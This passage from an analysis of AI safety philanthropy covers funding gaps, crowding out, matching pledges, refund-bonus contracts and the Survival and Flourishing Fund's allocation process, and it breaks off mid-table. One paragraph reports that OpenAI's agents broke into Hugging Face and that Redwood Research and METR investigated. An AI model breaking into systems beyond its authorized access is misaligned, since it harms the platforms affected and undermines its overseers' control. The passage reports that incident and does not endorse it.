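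Rejected applications could show what additional donations would fund. The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish disguised descriptions of projects it had narrowly turned down, so that donors could judge whether they were worth funding. A rejection rate alone is much less informative because it depends on who applies. For example, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The rejected applications may have been nearly as good as the funded ones, or not worth funding at all.

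Good applications can also fail for reasons other than a lack of money. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, acknowledged that confusion and backlash in 2026 had delayed decisions. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go forward, even though the round distributed more than twice the top of its forecast.

Shortages of people also reduce the returns on additional funding. Coefficient Giving notes that newcomers to AI safety often struggle to find mentors. More stipends do little if no experienced researchers are free to supervise the recipients, although returns may recover once earlier trainees can supervise others. But a lack of money sometimes causes the staff shortage. Of the 31 survey respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five volunteered that a lack of funding for top talent was the main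 bottleneck.

Grantmakers are short of staff too. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 come to about $13 million for each of its staff working on AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which specialises in urgent grants, has about one full-time employee and may move $25–40 million that year. Coefficient Giving could presumably spend faster if it examined each grant less closely. Whether that would do more good depends on how many bad grants the extra scrutiny prevents, and nobody has published an estimate.

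### Coefficient Giving's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that when outside donors ask for advice, it can typically recommend grants that it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. The marginal grant is the least valuable one that the foundation still makes.

It gave four reasons why other funders can do so much good:

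- Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, such as those to certain conservative groups working on AI policy.
- Many organisations need varied donors. A right-of-centre group benefits from identifiably right-of-centre money, and a group working on European policy from European money.
- Other funders can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. It admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants, and is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making some.
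- The field as a whole has too little money for the size of the risks.

Only the first two, gaps that Good Ventures can't or won't fill, can explain the multiple. If Good Ventures were willing and able to fund these opportunities on the same terms, it would move money to them from grants half as good. A general shortage of money raises the value of Good Ventures' own next grant too, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Blind spots don't explain the multiple either, since Coefficient Giving can't recommend a grant it has overlooked.

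The claim also has implications for crowding out. Suppose a dollar spent on Good Ventures' marginal grant is worth 1, a dollar spent on the recommended grant is worth m, and Good Ventures would otherwise have covered a share c of an outside donor's gift. That share frees Good Ventures' money for its marginal grant, so each dollar the outside donor gives is worth

m(1 − c) + c.

If m is 5, each dollar given is worth 5 with no crowding out, 3 with 50% crowding out, and 2 with 75%. With complete crowding out, each dollar is worth 1, no matter how good the grant is.

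Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether its range already accounts for how Good Ventures responds to other donors. If it does, crowding out must be incomplete for these grants, though it could still be large for the best of them. If the range describes only the quality of the grants, a donor also has to consider what Good Ventures would have done otherwise. It would probably have done little, because the most plausible reason such good grants remain unfunded is a restriction on Good Ventures. This reasoning doesn't apply to grants that Good Ventures makes willingly, where another donor's dollar is worth about one Good Ventures dollar.

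An outside gift sometimes leads Good Ventures to give a grantee more. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. If a dollar does m times as much good at the grantee as at Good Ventures' marginal grant, the two dollars produce 2m of value, and the marginal grant loses 1. The outside dollar's multiple is therefore 2m − 1, so a grantee 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant would be enough to produce a multiple of 2.

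Coefficient Giving says that other donors' money could do two to five times as much good as its main funder's last dollar, but it published neither a list of the grants involved nor the calculation behind that range. It has an interest in the claim, which appears in an appeal to donors giving at least $250,000 a year. It was already advising more than 20 such donors, and a year later it appointed a managing director to oversee the expansion of its advisory work. However, the claim also reflects poorly on both Coefficient Giving and its main funder. The idea that restrictions leave good grants unfunded is more credible than the numbers.

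The multiple may also have changed since. As Good Ventures spends more, its marginal grant should become less valuable, which would raise the multiple for gaps it can't fill. But other funders have also grown and may have already filled the best of these gaps. And a donor with $10,000 doesn't have Coefficient Giving's staff to choose a portfolio of grants for her, so she has to find these gaps herself.

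### Gaps the largest funder leaves and gaps it would fill

A project's published gap doesn't tell a small donor which kind of gap it is.

| Why the gap is open | Example | Main effect of a small gift |
|---|---|---|
| The large funder won't pay | Lobbying, some partisan policy groups | More of the work |
| The group needs several donors | Organisations that scrutinise AI companies | More work, and more independence |
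| The large funder hasn't had time to look | New or very small projects | More work, at least until a large grant arrives |
| The large funder hasn't paid yet but will | Established labs that it already supports | More money for the large funder's other grants |

In the last row, the large donor is funging, so its other grants decide how much good the gift does.

Political work is the clearest example of a gap that the large funder won't fill. American charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts may do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. Other nonprofits can lobby without limit, but gifts to them aren't deductible. Private foundations face tight restrictions on paying for lobbying. Individuals can fund lobbying and candidates more freely, though the law caps what they can give directly to a candidate.

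A large funder may also decline to fund political work because it can't tell whether the work would help. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this "sign uncertainty". For many policy goals, Open Philanthropy didn't know whether success would be good or bad for society in the long run, and this was often reason enough not to pursue them. A small donor who funds such work is assuming that her judgment is better than the large funder's. She may be right, but the lack of other donors is not evidence that her money will do a lot of good.

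More money from the same source doesn't make groups that scrutinise AI companies more independent. Bollinger and colleagues argue that their proposed monitoring body should take no money from the companies it watches, either directly or through other foundations. They are also wary of relying on a few philanthropists, who answer to no electorate, live mostly in the United States and could influence which risks the body looks for.

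Redwood Research depends heavily on one philanthropic funder. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces much of Redwood's money to a single Coefficient Giving grant of $36.6 million. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood and another nonprofit, METR, to investigate. Philanthropy let Redwood do the work without depending on OpenAI for funding.

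Funders other than Coefficient Giving can also provide independent money. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The *AI safety funder bulletin* cites a job posting in which Astralis said it had mobilised over $60 million in 2026. Much of that was presumably for work in Asia and Europe, where Astralis specialises.

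Small and controversial projects can also go unfunded. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund, argued that other funders often made only large grants, kept to established research areas, had conflicts of interest or avoided work that might bring bad publicity. It said the fund would probably need well over $1 million a year to cover what they left out. In August 2026 the fund announced that it was closing and would give away its remaining money, roughly $2.8 million, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons.

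Other funders now support some of the same work. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give $4 million in 2026. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people can approve quick grants from a combined budget of around $20 million. Small projects therefore look less neglected than they did when the appeal came out. Controversial projects may be no less neglected, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its support for one researcher in October 2026 because of his public statements.

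A gap can also change from one kind to another. Timaeus, a small group that studies how neural networks develop during training, asked for donations on the funding platform Manifund in 2024. It has since merged into Resolution, one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees. FutureSearch notes that recent large grants heavily dilute the effect of small gifts to the same researchers. But a gift in 2024 might have kept the group together until the large funder arrived, so the group's finances in 2026 may be a poor guide to whether that gift was needed.

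Large funders also don't always fill small gaps. The Center on Long-Term Risk began raising $400,000 for an expansion in 2025, and FutureSearch reports that most of the gap was still open in late July 2026, although grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others covered the group's basic costs. The large funders may have decided the expansion wasn't worth the money or never considered it, or small donors may have expected the large funders to step in. An outsider can't tell which of these happened, but each has different implications for the next donor.

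Checking what a group has already received is also difficult. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving's public database omits its recent large grants to Resolution and Redwood, and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. At the start of November 2026, the OpenAI Foundation still hadn't listed the recipients of the grants it described in June. Lightcone Commons had apparently decided how to distribute about $45 million but hadn't published the results. Coordination could therefore fail even if nobody was trying to free ride, because a careful donor could give to a lab whose gap had closed weeks earlier.

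### Whether individuals should still pay for research

By September 2026, large funders were paying for much more AI safety research than a year earlier, and Astral Codex Ten was steering small donors towards political donations.

People who favour political donations argue that research groups now receive tens of millions of dollars at a time, while companies greatly outspend safety advocates on lobbying. They add that research reduces risk only if AI companies use it, which companies under competitive pressure may not do unless the law requires it. Large foundations also find political work hard to fund, so an individual's donation is less likely to replace money they would have given.

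Defenders of research reply that large funding totals are weak evidence about any particular gap. Small donors can support a new project before it has the track record that a large funder wants. Lobbying is also hard to judge from outside, because much of it happens in private. Others object that the argument depends too much on tax categories, since some charities that campaign on AI risk can accept tax-deductible gifts and are short of money too.

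Tax makes the comparison less favourable to political gifts. Since 2026, Americans in the top federal bracket can save at most 35 cents per deductible dollar, and they can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income. Someone who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity can deduct $975,000 and saves $341,250, so the gift costs her $658,750. Gifts to a group that lobbies without limit aren't deductible, so for the same cost she could give it only $658,750. Each of those dollars would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the charitable gift. This difference doesn't apply to donors who can't deduct their charitable gifts.

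The 1.5 figure applies only if the two gifts would otherwise do equal good per dollar. If a research gift frees Good Ventures' money for its marginal grant, which is worth 1 per dollar, a political gift has to be worth more than about 1.5 per dollar. If the research gift fills a gap that Good Ventures can't fill and that is worth 3 per dollar, the political gift has to be worth more than about 4.6 per dollar. Advocates of political giving usually compare it with giving to a large, well-funded lab, which is the comparison that most favors their case.

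Much of the disagreement is therefore about which research groups each side has in mind. The case for redirecting money is strong when a donor is about to give $10,000 to a lab that Coefficient Giving will support anyway. It is much weaker when the donor could fund a capable researcher who has three months of money left and no large funder interested. Even the gift to the lab isn't wasted if the donor thinks well of Coefficient Giving's other grants, because it can free up money for them.

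Donors also have to decide when to give. Some want to give quickly, because they expect a lot of new money within a few years and think that people hired or trained now will be able to use it well. But if the new donors would have funded the same project in 2028, a gift in 2026 lets the work start two years earlier and adds little after that. Early gifts make the most sense when a delay would do harm, such as causing a group to lose its staff.

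### New donors with the same employer

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told the news site Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. According to TNW, the figure closely follows an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion annually.

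AI safety would receive only an unspecified part of this estimated $37 billion. One per cent would be $370 million, a little more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The total depends on share prices. If they halved, it would fall to $18.5 billion at the same rate of giving. Ransohoff suggests that it could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

New money would raise AI safety funding by less than its full amount if existing donors gave less in response. If newcomers paid for established labs, Good Ventures could move some of its own money to other causes, as the impartial donors did in the earlier example. That would be sensible, but $370 million from AI company staff might then increase funding for AI safety work by much less than $370 million.

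Some people worry more about who the new donors are. These donors will often share an employer, colleagues, a financial interest in the company's success and a handful of advisers. Even if they give in good faith, they may therefore favor research that helps their company over research suggesting that it should stop. But AI company staff disagree about many things, and some may fund their employer's critics. Good evidence would come from comparing, over several years, how fast funding grows for groups that do and don't call for binding limits on AI companies.

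Several AI safety funders share donors and evaluators. Moskovitz's money supports Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and Lightcone Commons. Tallinn also funds the last two, and thezvi has evaluated applications for both. The head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates for Lightcone Commons, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. A group that wins grants from three of these funders may therefore have convinced fewer evaluators and donors than it appears.

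Similar donors are easier to coordinate, but they leave the same gaps. Suppose an unusual project has a 30% chance of appealing to any one adviser. If five donors use different advisers who judge independently, the chance that at least one donor funds it is 83%. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is 30%.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures would normally keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in for charitable reasons, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to separate Coefficient Giving's financial interests from its policy work, but it doesn't affect its backers' other investments, or donors whose wealth comes from working at an AI company.

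### When donors disagree about which research is useful

The standard model treats AI safety research as a single good that every donor wants. Donors who disagree about which research is useful have less reason to free ride, because another donor's gift is a poor substitute for their own.

The earlier two-donor example shows how much this can matter. Each donor has 30 and divides it between herself and research, but now each gives to a different lab. Let s be the value to her of a dollar given to the other donor's lab, compared with a dollar given to her own. Her utility is

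ln(30 − her gift) + ln(her gift + s × the other gift),

and in equilibrium each donor gives 30/(2 + s).

| Value to her of a dollar for the other lab | Each gives | Best for both if they gave equally |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for her own (s = 1) | 10 | 15 |
| Half as much (s = 0.5) | 12 | 15 |
| Nothing (s = 0) | 15 | 15 |
| Harm half as large as the good her own does (s = −0.5) | 20 | 15 |

If the donors agree completely, each gives 10, as before. If each thinks the other's lab is useless, neither gains from the other's gift, so neither free rides and each gives the best amount. If each thinks the other's lab does harm, they give too much, because each is partly trying to offset the other. Uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms makes this last case a real possibility, especially for policy work. Two donors could spend heavily on opposing campaigns and both wish they had agreed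 to spend less.

Researchers agree much more about what funding could achieve in some areas of AI safety than in others. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, respondents scored what $10 million could achieve in an area on a scale of 1 to 5. The 16 scores for detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities in AI models had a variance of 0.20, so nearly everyone gave similar answers. The 12 scores for AI designs whose safety can be verified had a variance of 2.97, so some respondents must have thought the money would do a lot and others that it would do very little. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts, also divided respondents.

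If donors share these views, most of them want tests of dangerous abilities, so free riding is a bigger concern for those tests than for verifiable designs. A donor who believes in verifiable designs can't count on others to pay for them, so she has more reason to fund them herself. But the survey covered researchers, and donors may follow an adviser where researchers disagree.

Results are unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. Campos and Schiff point out that the dangers these donors worry about may only appear in the future, which limits what donors can learn about which strategies work. A malaria charity can estimate the deaths it prevented from the number of nets it handed out, but two AI safety donors can read the same lab's papers for years and still disagree about whether its work has made anyone safer.

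## Matching, conditional pledges and limits on one donor's share

Donors who disagree about which lab does the best work can still agree on how to share costs. A donor can offer to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, pledge money on the condition that others give enough, or refuse to pay more than a certain share of a group's budget. Each of these changes what another donor's gift achieves.

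### What a matched gift adds

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations to Modeling Cooperation, a small group that builds software for studying competition between AI developers. The fund would add a dollar for each dollar other donors gave, up to $26,000, but only if their donations reached $10,000.

The effect of a $1,000 gift therefore depends on how much other donors give by the deadline. Manifund, the platform hosting the campaign, also returns pledges if a project misses its minimum goal. The last column of the table assumes that this goal is also $10,000.

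| Others give | Group's gain from another $1,000, if it keeps gifts below the minimum | Group's gain, if donors get those gifts back |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $9,000 | $11,000 | $20,000 |
| $15,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $26,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A donor can't know in advance which row she is in. But if donors get their money back when the total falls short of the minimum, even a 10% chance that hers is the gift that reaches $10,000 is worth $2,000 to the group on average, as much as a guaranteed match. These gains can't be added up across donors. If ten people give $1,000 each, the group would have received nothing had any one of them not given, but it receives $20,000 in total, not $200,000.

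Matching crowds out less giving than an outright grant does, at least in theory. In the logarithmic example, two self-interested donors each have 30 and give 10, for a total of 20. If an outsider matches their gifts one for one, each still gives 10 and the project gets 40. The match doubles both the total and what each extra unit adds to it, so an extra unit raises the total by the same percentage as before. If the outsider instead gives 20 outright, the donors cut their gifts and the project gets only 26.7.

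The advantage disappears if the match is certain to run out. Suppose the outsider matches only the first 6 that the donors give. The donors know they will give more than that, so they treat the match as a grant of 6, which raises the total only to 22, as before. Someone who is sure Modeling Cooperation will raise more than $26,000 should likewise treat the fund's money as already given.

Even a genuine match may not double the good a gift does, because the fund then has less money for other things. If the fund's matching dollar would have done k times as much good elsewhere as at Modeling Cooperation, a matched dollar achieves 2 − k times as much as an unmatched one. That is 1.5 times as much if the fund's alternative is half as good, and no more if the alternative is equally good. The fund does not say where unclaimed matching money goes.

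### The fund's matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began its matching programme in 2025, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the terms. The S-Process is the fund's usual way of combining several evaluators' judgments. Applicants who opt in to matching propose a matching rate, a sum they would like as an ordinary grant, a target for outside donations and a deadline.

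In the fund's example, an institute asks for an ordinary grant of $35,000 and a two-to-one match on the next $50,000 it raises. If the fund recommends $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 outright and can claim the other $65,000 by raising $32,500. If the fund recommends only $20,000, the institute gets all of it as an ordinary grant.

The $10,000 minimum in Modeling Cooperation's campaign probably comes from the fund's general rule that it pays each group either at least $10,000 in matching money per quarter or nothing. The rule saves paperwork, but nothing suggests that the group needs $10,000 before it can do its work, so the rule imposes a threshold on a project that could use smaller sums. Groups claim matches quarterly, so on a literal reading, a group that raised $9,000 in each of two quarters would get no match, while one that raised $18,000 in a single quarter would get $18,000.

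The fund's formula gives higher scores to applicants who ask for a match. It calculates how much good a grant would do with and without the outside money attributed to the match, then multiplies the applicant's score by the ratio between them. If every dollar were equally useful and the group claimed its whole pledge, a one-for-one match would double the score, a match of four dollars for each dollar raised would increase it by a quarter, and a match of 25 cents for each dollar raised would multiply it by five. The formula also accounts for the chance that a group won't raise enough to claim everything.

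A common objection to matching is that it misleads people when the money would have been given anyway. If the fund would have paid the $26,000 regardless, donors are wrong to think they unlocked it, and the match only advertises a grant. The fund is also wrong to credit its match with gifts that donors would have made without it.

The fund's rules make the second mistake more likely. Donations that arrive after the announcement count even if the donor had already promised them or had never heard of the match. Suppose the fund matches $100,000 in donations one for one, but half of that money would have come anyway. The grant and the additional gifts total $150,000, so the formula should multiply the score by 1.5, not 2. The fund's outline of the formula mentions no such discount. The timing rule also gives supporters a reason to delay, because a gift that arrives while the fund is still considering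 the application earns no match.

It is harder to tell whether donors have been misled about the fund's own money. Modeling Cooperation says it will not receive the match if the campaign fails, and the fund describes its pledges as a strong intention but not binding. But $26,000 is less than 0.05% of what the fund recommended in its 2026 round, and the fund might find it hard to refuse the money if the group fell a little short and the evaluators still admired its work. If the fund always paid anyway, it would be filling whatever gap remained, and donors would eventually notice.

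GiveWell rejected matching in 2015 partly because it would have let individuals determine where Good Ventures' money went. The Survival and Flourishing Fund counts this as an advantage, and the goals of its matching programme include deferring to other donors about the size of a group's budget, along with bringing in more funders. Deferring to them makes sense if they know something about the group, but less so if they give because of the match.

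Matching can work without a published funding gap because donors need only the matching terms and the total raised so far to calculate the match. Modeling Cooperation's supporters could do this without knowing that the group costs about $90,000 a year to run, but they need that figure to judge whether another dollar is useful.

### Whether matches bring in more money

Karlan and List ran the best-known field test of matching, reported in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). They wrote to more than 50,000 previous donors to a nonprofit and offered some of them a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. Offering a match raised the share of people who gave and the revenue per letter. Offering two or three dollars worked no better than offering one.

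This pattern is odd if donors treat a match as a discount. A three-for-one match means each dollar the charity receives costs the donor 25 cents, compared with 50 cents at one for one, and people usually buy more when the price halves. The donors may instead have taken the offer as a sign that somebody had faith in the charity, or as a reason to give now. Either way, the three-for-one match cost the matching donor three times as much as a one-for-one match and drew the same response.

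The effect of matching also varied widely between states. J-PAL's *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States* reports that the match raised revenue per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and had little effect in the others. The average effect is not a reliable guide to how AI safety donors would respond, since they differ from the donors in both groups of states.

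In a later experiment, reported in *Small matches and charitable giving*, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) wrote to nearly 20,000 previous donors and found only weak evidence that matching increased giving. A match could reduce giving when it was below one for one and the letter suggested a gift as high as $75. This matters for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's applicants because its formula gives the largest advantage to matches below one for one.

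Other experiments compared offering a match with announcing the same money as a gift. Rondeau and List (2008) found that the announcement raised contributions in the field while the match did not. Huck and Rasul (2011), who wrote to people who had attended the opera in Munich, concluded that the opera would have done better to announce its large gift without offering a match. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that a match crowds out less giving than a grant. One explanation is that a large unconditional gift is better evidence of quality, because the giver hasn't waited to see what others do.

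All of these experiments used mass appeals, and most of the gifts were small. An AI safety donor deciding whether to give $10,000 will probably read the terms more closely and may ask what happens to unclaimed matching funds. Each experiment also measured only one charity's income. If a match moves $10,000 to Modeling Cooperation from another safety group, the campaign succeeds but the field has no more money than before.

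### Pledges that come back if the target is missed

A refund removes the risk of paying for a project that never happens. Bagnoli and Lipman study a simple refund scheme in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989). People pledge whatever they like towards a project with a known cost. If the pledges cover the cost, the project goes ahead, and otherwise everyone gets their money back.

Suppose the project costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people. If each pledges 0.5, both gain 0.1 and neither wants to change their pledge. But if each expects the other to pledge nothing, neither will pay the full cost of 1, so both pledging nothing is also an equilibrium.

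Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible donors would avoid the bad outcome. Neither has a reason to pledge more than 0.6, since she would lose money if the project went ahead. Each can therefore expect the other to pledge at most 0.6, so a pledge below 0.4 can never complete the project. A larger pledge might, and the donor pays nothing if the total falls short. Once both have reasoned this way, the project goes ahead in every remaining equilibrium.

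The argument requires donors to know what the project is worth to each other and to trust each other to follow several steps of reasoning. Bagnoli and Lipman say that a little uncertainty does little harm, but that more could lead people to pledge too little. Bagnoli and McKee (1991), in *Voluntary Contribution Games*, found support for the prediction in the laboratory, but participants there knew the target and everyone else's income and valuation, and AI safety donors rarely know that much.

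Refunds also work badly when a group could do a smaller version of the project. Bagnoli and Lipman use streetlights as their example, and the same arithmetic applies to hiring researchers. Suppose the first hire costs 1 and is worth 1 to each of two donors, and the second costs 1.3 and is worth 0.7 to each. Both hires are worth making, since the second brings 1.4 in total benefits. But to cover the total cost of 2.3, one donor has to pay at least 1.15. If she cuts her pledge by 1, the group can still make the first hire. She saves 1 and loses only the 0.7 that the second hire was worth to her, so she won't keep to an agreement to fund both.

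Their solution is to collect the money in stages and stop as soon as one fails. The group would raise money for the first researcher, then for the second. A donor who holds back in the second round loses the second hire and can't rely on the group to scale back its plans to fit the shortfall. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which wanted a researcher and a community coordinator, could have run its appeal this way.

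### Paying people when a campaign fails

The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version of the refund scheme. In an ordinary refund scheme, someone who expects the others to refuse gains nothing by pledging, so any small inconvenience is enough to deter her. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998), if the campaign fails, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged.

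In the earlier example, a lab needs 100 to open and is worth 15 to each of ten donors. The organiser asks each donor to pledge 10 and will go ahead only if all ten do. The table shows one donor's gain.

| Her choice | The other nine all pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't pledge | 0 | 0 |
| Pledges, with a refund if the campaign fails | 5 | 0 |
| Pledges, with a refund and a bonus of 1 if it fails | 5 | 1 |

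With only a refund, a donor who expects someone to refuse has no reason to pledge. With the bonus, she does better by pledging no matter what the others do. All ten therefore pledge, the lab opens, and the organiser pays no bonus. If one donor refused by mistake, the organiser would owe 9 in bonuses.

Requiring everyone to pledge makes this work, but it also lets one person stop the project by refusing. If the organiser instead needs any ten of twenty interested donors, someone who expects ten others to pledge gains 15 by staying out and only 5 by joining. The bonus removes the fear that nobody else will pay, but donors would still rather have others pay. In Tabarrok's model, exactly ten donors pledge and the lab still opens, but the model doesn't determine which ten.

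Tabarrok also considers donors who know only their own valuations of the project. In one example, these valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the project costs nothing to provide, so it is always worth having. An organiser who wants to maximise profit requires about half of a large group to accept, and the project goes ahead only about half the time. When it fails, the bonuses are roughly as large as the price each person would have paid. A nonprofit organiser would presumably set easier terms, but it would still risk owing money after a failure.

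### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses with students at Purdue University. Each group of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, with two projects open at a time. A project was worth between 20 and 100 experimental dollars to each student, who knew only her own value, and everyone could watch the pledges arrive. Some projects offered a bonus of 20% of each pledge if they missed the target, and others offered it only on pledges made in the first minute.

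| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonuses paid per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate significantly (p = 0.024 and p = 0.005), and the difference between them was not significant. In failed campaigns, about 22% of the students had pledged nothing without a bonus, compared with about 8% with one. A smaller early bonus of 10% had little effect, with 49% of those campaigns succeeding.

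Limiting the bonus to early pledges mainly made it cheaper. When every pledge earned a bonus, students tended to wait, and many campaigns were decided in the last few seconds. Cason and colleagues calculate that if the project had really cost 250 and the organiser had kept the rest, she would have averaged 25 per campaign with no bonus, 17 with a bonus on all pledges, and 32 with an early bonus. If the project had cost 273, she would have averaged 16 with the early bonus and 15 with no bonus.

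Every project in the experiment was worth more to the group than it cost, so the results show that bonuses help good projects raise money, but not whether they also help bad ones. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that bonuses can help donors tell good projects from bad ones, because an organiser with a strong project is less likely to have to pay them. They report experimental support for this.

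There is little evidence from real fundraising. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) ran a pilot outside the laboratory, in which contributors to a fund for paying farmers could receive a similar payment. In his summary of the research, *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok relied on laboratory experiments to support his claim that bonuses work.

A reader of *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried that people who don't care about a project would pledge in the hope of a bonus, and might even sabotage the campaign. The risk of losing the pledge limits this problem somewhat. With a 20% bonus, someone who places no value on the lab and pledges 10 gains 2 if the campaign fails and loses 10 if it succeeds. She should pledge only if she thinks the campaign has at least an 83% chance of failing, and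 her pledge makes failure less likely. Sabotage is a more serious risk when a few people have pledged large sums.

A bigger problem for a small AI safety group is finding someone to pay the bonuses. If the Center on Long-Term Risk had offered a 20% bonus and pledges had stopped at $360,000, it would have owed $72,000 and still had nothing to spend on its expansion. A large funder could cover that risk, but it would rather give the missing $40,000 than pay $72,000 in bonuses. Once pledges passed about $333,000, filling the gap would cost less than paying the bonuses. Donors who worked this out could stop there, and the funder would again be left to fill the gap.

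Conditional pledges need a published target, because donors pay only if the pledges reach it. If the target is too high, a useful project can fail for lack of money it didn't need, and if it is too low, the group collects the pledges but can't do the work. The method therefore suits projects whose size is known in advance. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk by Tabarrok, contrasts it on this point with quadratic funding, which can help reveal what people want.

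### When a large funder won't pay for everything

A large funder can also limit its share of a group's budget. This protects the group if the funder later changes its mind, and it leaves part of the budget for other donors to fund. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a grantee's main funder withdrew, often no other funder could replace it as the majority funder. The risk is greatest for groups that have grown quickly on one large grant.

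A cap's effect on other donors depends on whether it limits the funder's share of the planned budget or of the money actually raised. A funder that will pay at most half of the planned budget is splitting, the approach GiveWell had Good Ventures take in 2015. If the cap is half of the money actually raised, the funder can give only as much as the other donors do, so the cap works like a one-for-one match.

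No AI safety funder appears to have published a fixed percentage limit on its share of a grantee's funding. The closest equivalent is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges, which the fund hopes will make its grantees more robust and independent. If a group takes its whole award as a match, the fund supplies at most half of the money when it matches donations one for one, at most a fifth when it pays 25 cents per dollar donated, and at most four fifths when it pays four dollars. But applicants choose the rate and can also ask for an ordinary grant, so the limit applies only to groups that choose it.

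The fund also tries to ensure that the rest comes from someone else by refusing to match money that comes, even indirectly, from a funder of the same round. Coefficient Giving's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, joined the 2026 round, so if the fund applied this rule literally, a Coefficient Giving grant could not have unlocked a match that year. That would be good for independence, but it would exclude the donor most able to help.

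The largest grantees may not be able to raise enough from other donors to meet a cap on one donor's share. Coefficient Giving's commitment to Redwood Research is more than $35 million a year. Reducing Coefficient Giving's share to half without cutting the grant would require another $35 million from other donors, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025. By the estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, other funders are growing faster than Coefficient Giving, so such a cap is becoming easier to meet.

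Introductions to other donors can help groups raise the rest of their budgets. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, offered to share strong applications with more than twenty other philanthropists if the applicants agreed. It warned that each gave far less than it did and was usually interested in only a narrow subset of its recommendations. A group that raises the other half of its budget this way has more donors, but they may all rely on the same adviser.

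If nobody supplies the rest, the funder's principle harms the group. Modeling Cooperation says even the full $52,000, half from donors and half from the fund, would pay for only seven months. It would need about $38,000 more to run for a full year at its current size. If the campaign failed, the group expects it would pause or wind down its research, and the Intelligence Rising workshops would lose the developers of their main software. A group raising money has reason to describe failure in stark terms, but a team with one lead engineer and two part-time staff has little room to cut.

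A large funder can reduce this danger by announcing its limit a year or more ahead, or by lowering its share gradually. Other donors need to know the group's budget, the funder's limit, and whether the funder has finished giving.

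## Rules for dividing several donors' money among projects

A match or a cap determines who pays for one project, but donors who support dozens of the same groups have to decide this for many projects at once. An allocation rule turns the donors' budgets and opinions into a list of grants. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Open Philanthropy called on academics in 2017 to develop such rules, both to combine its staff's views and to coordinate with other foundations.

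### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) already uses a rule of this kind, called the S-process, short for "simulation process". *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* credits it to Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. In each round, evaluators read the applications and meet several times with the funders. For every application, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good she thinks the next dollar would do. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero where the group could use no more money.

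A program then spends the money in small steps. In Lightcone Commons' version, as thezvi describes it, participants take turns, and each gives to the project with the highest value on her own curve, given what the projects have already received.

In this example, two evaluators, Carol and Dan, can each direct $300,000 to labs X and Y. The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks successive $100,000 gifts to each lab would do. Neither thinks a fifth gift to the same lab would do any good.

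| | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol's value for X | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
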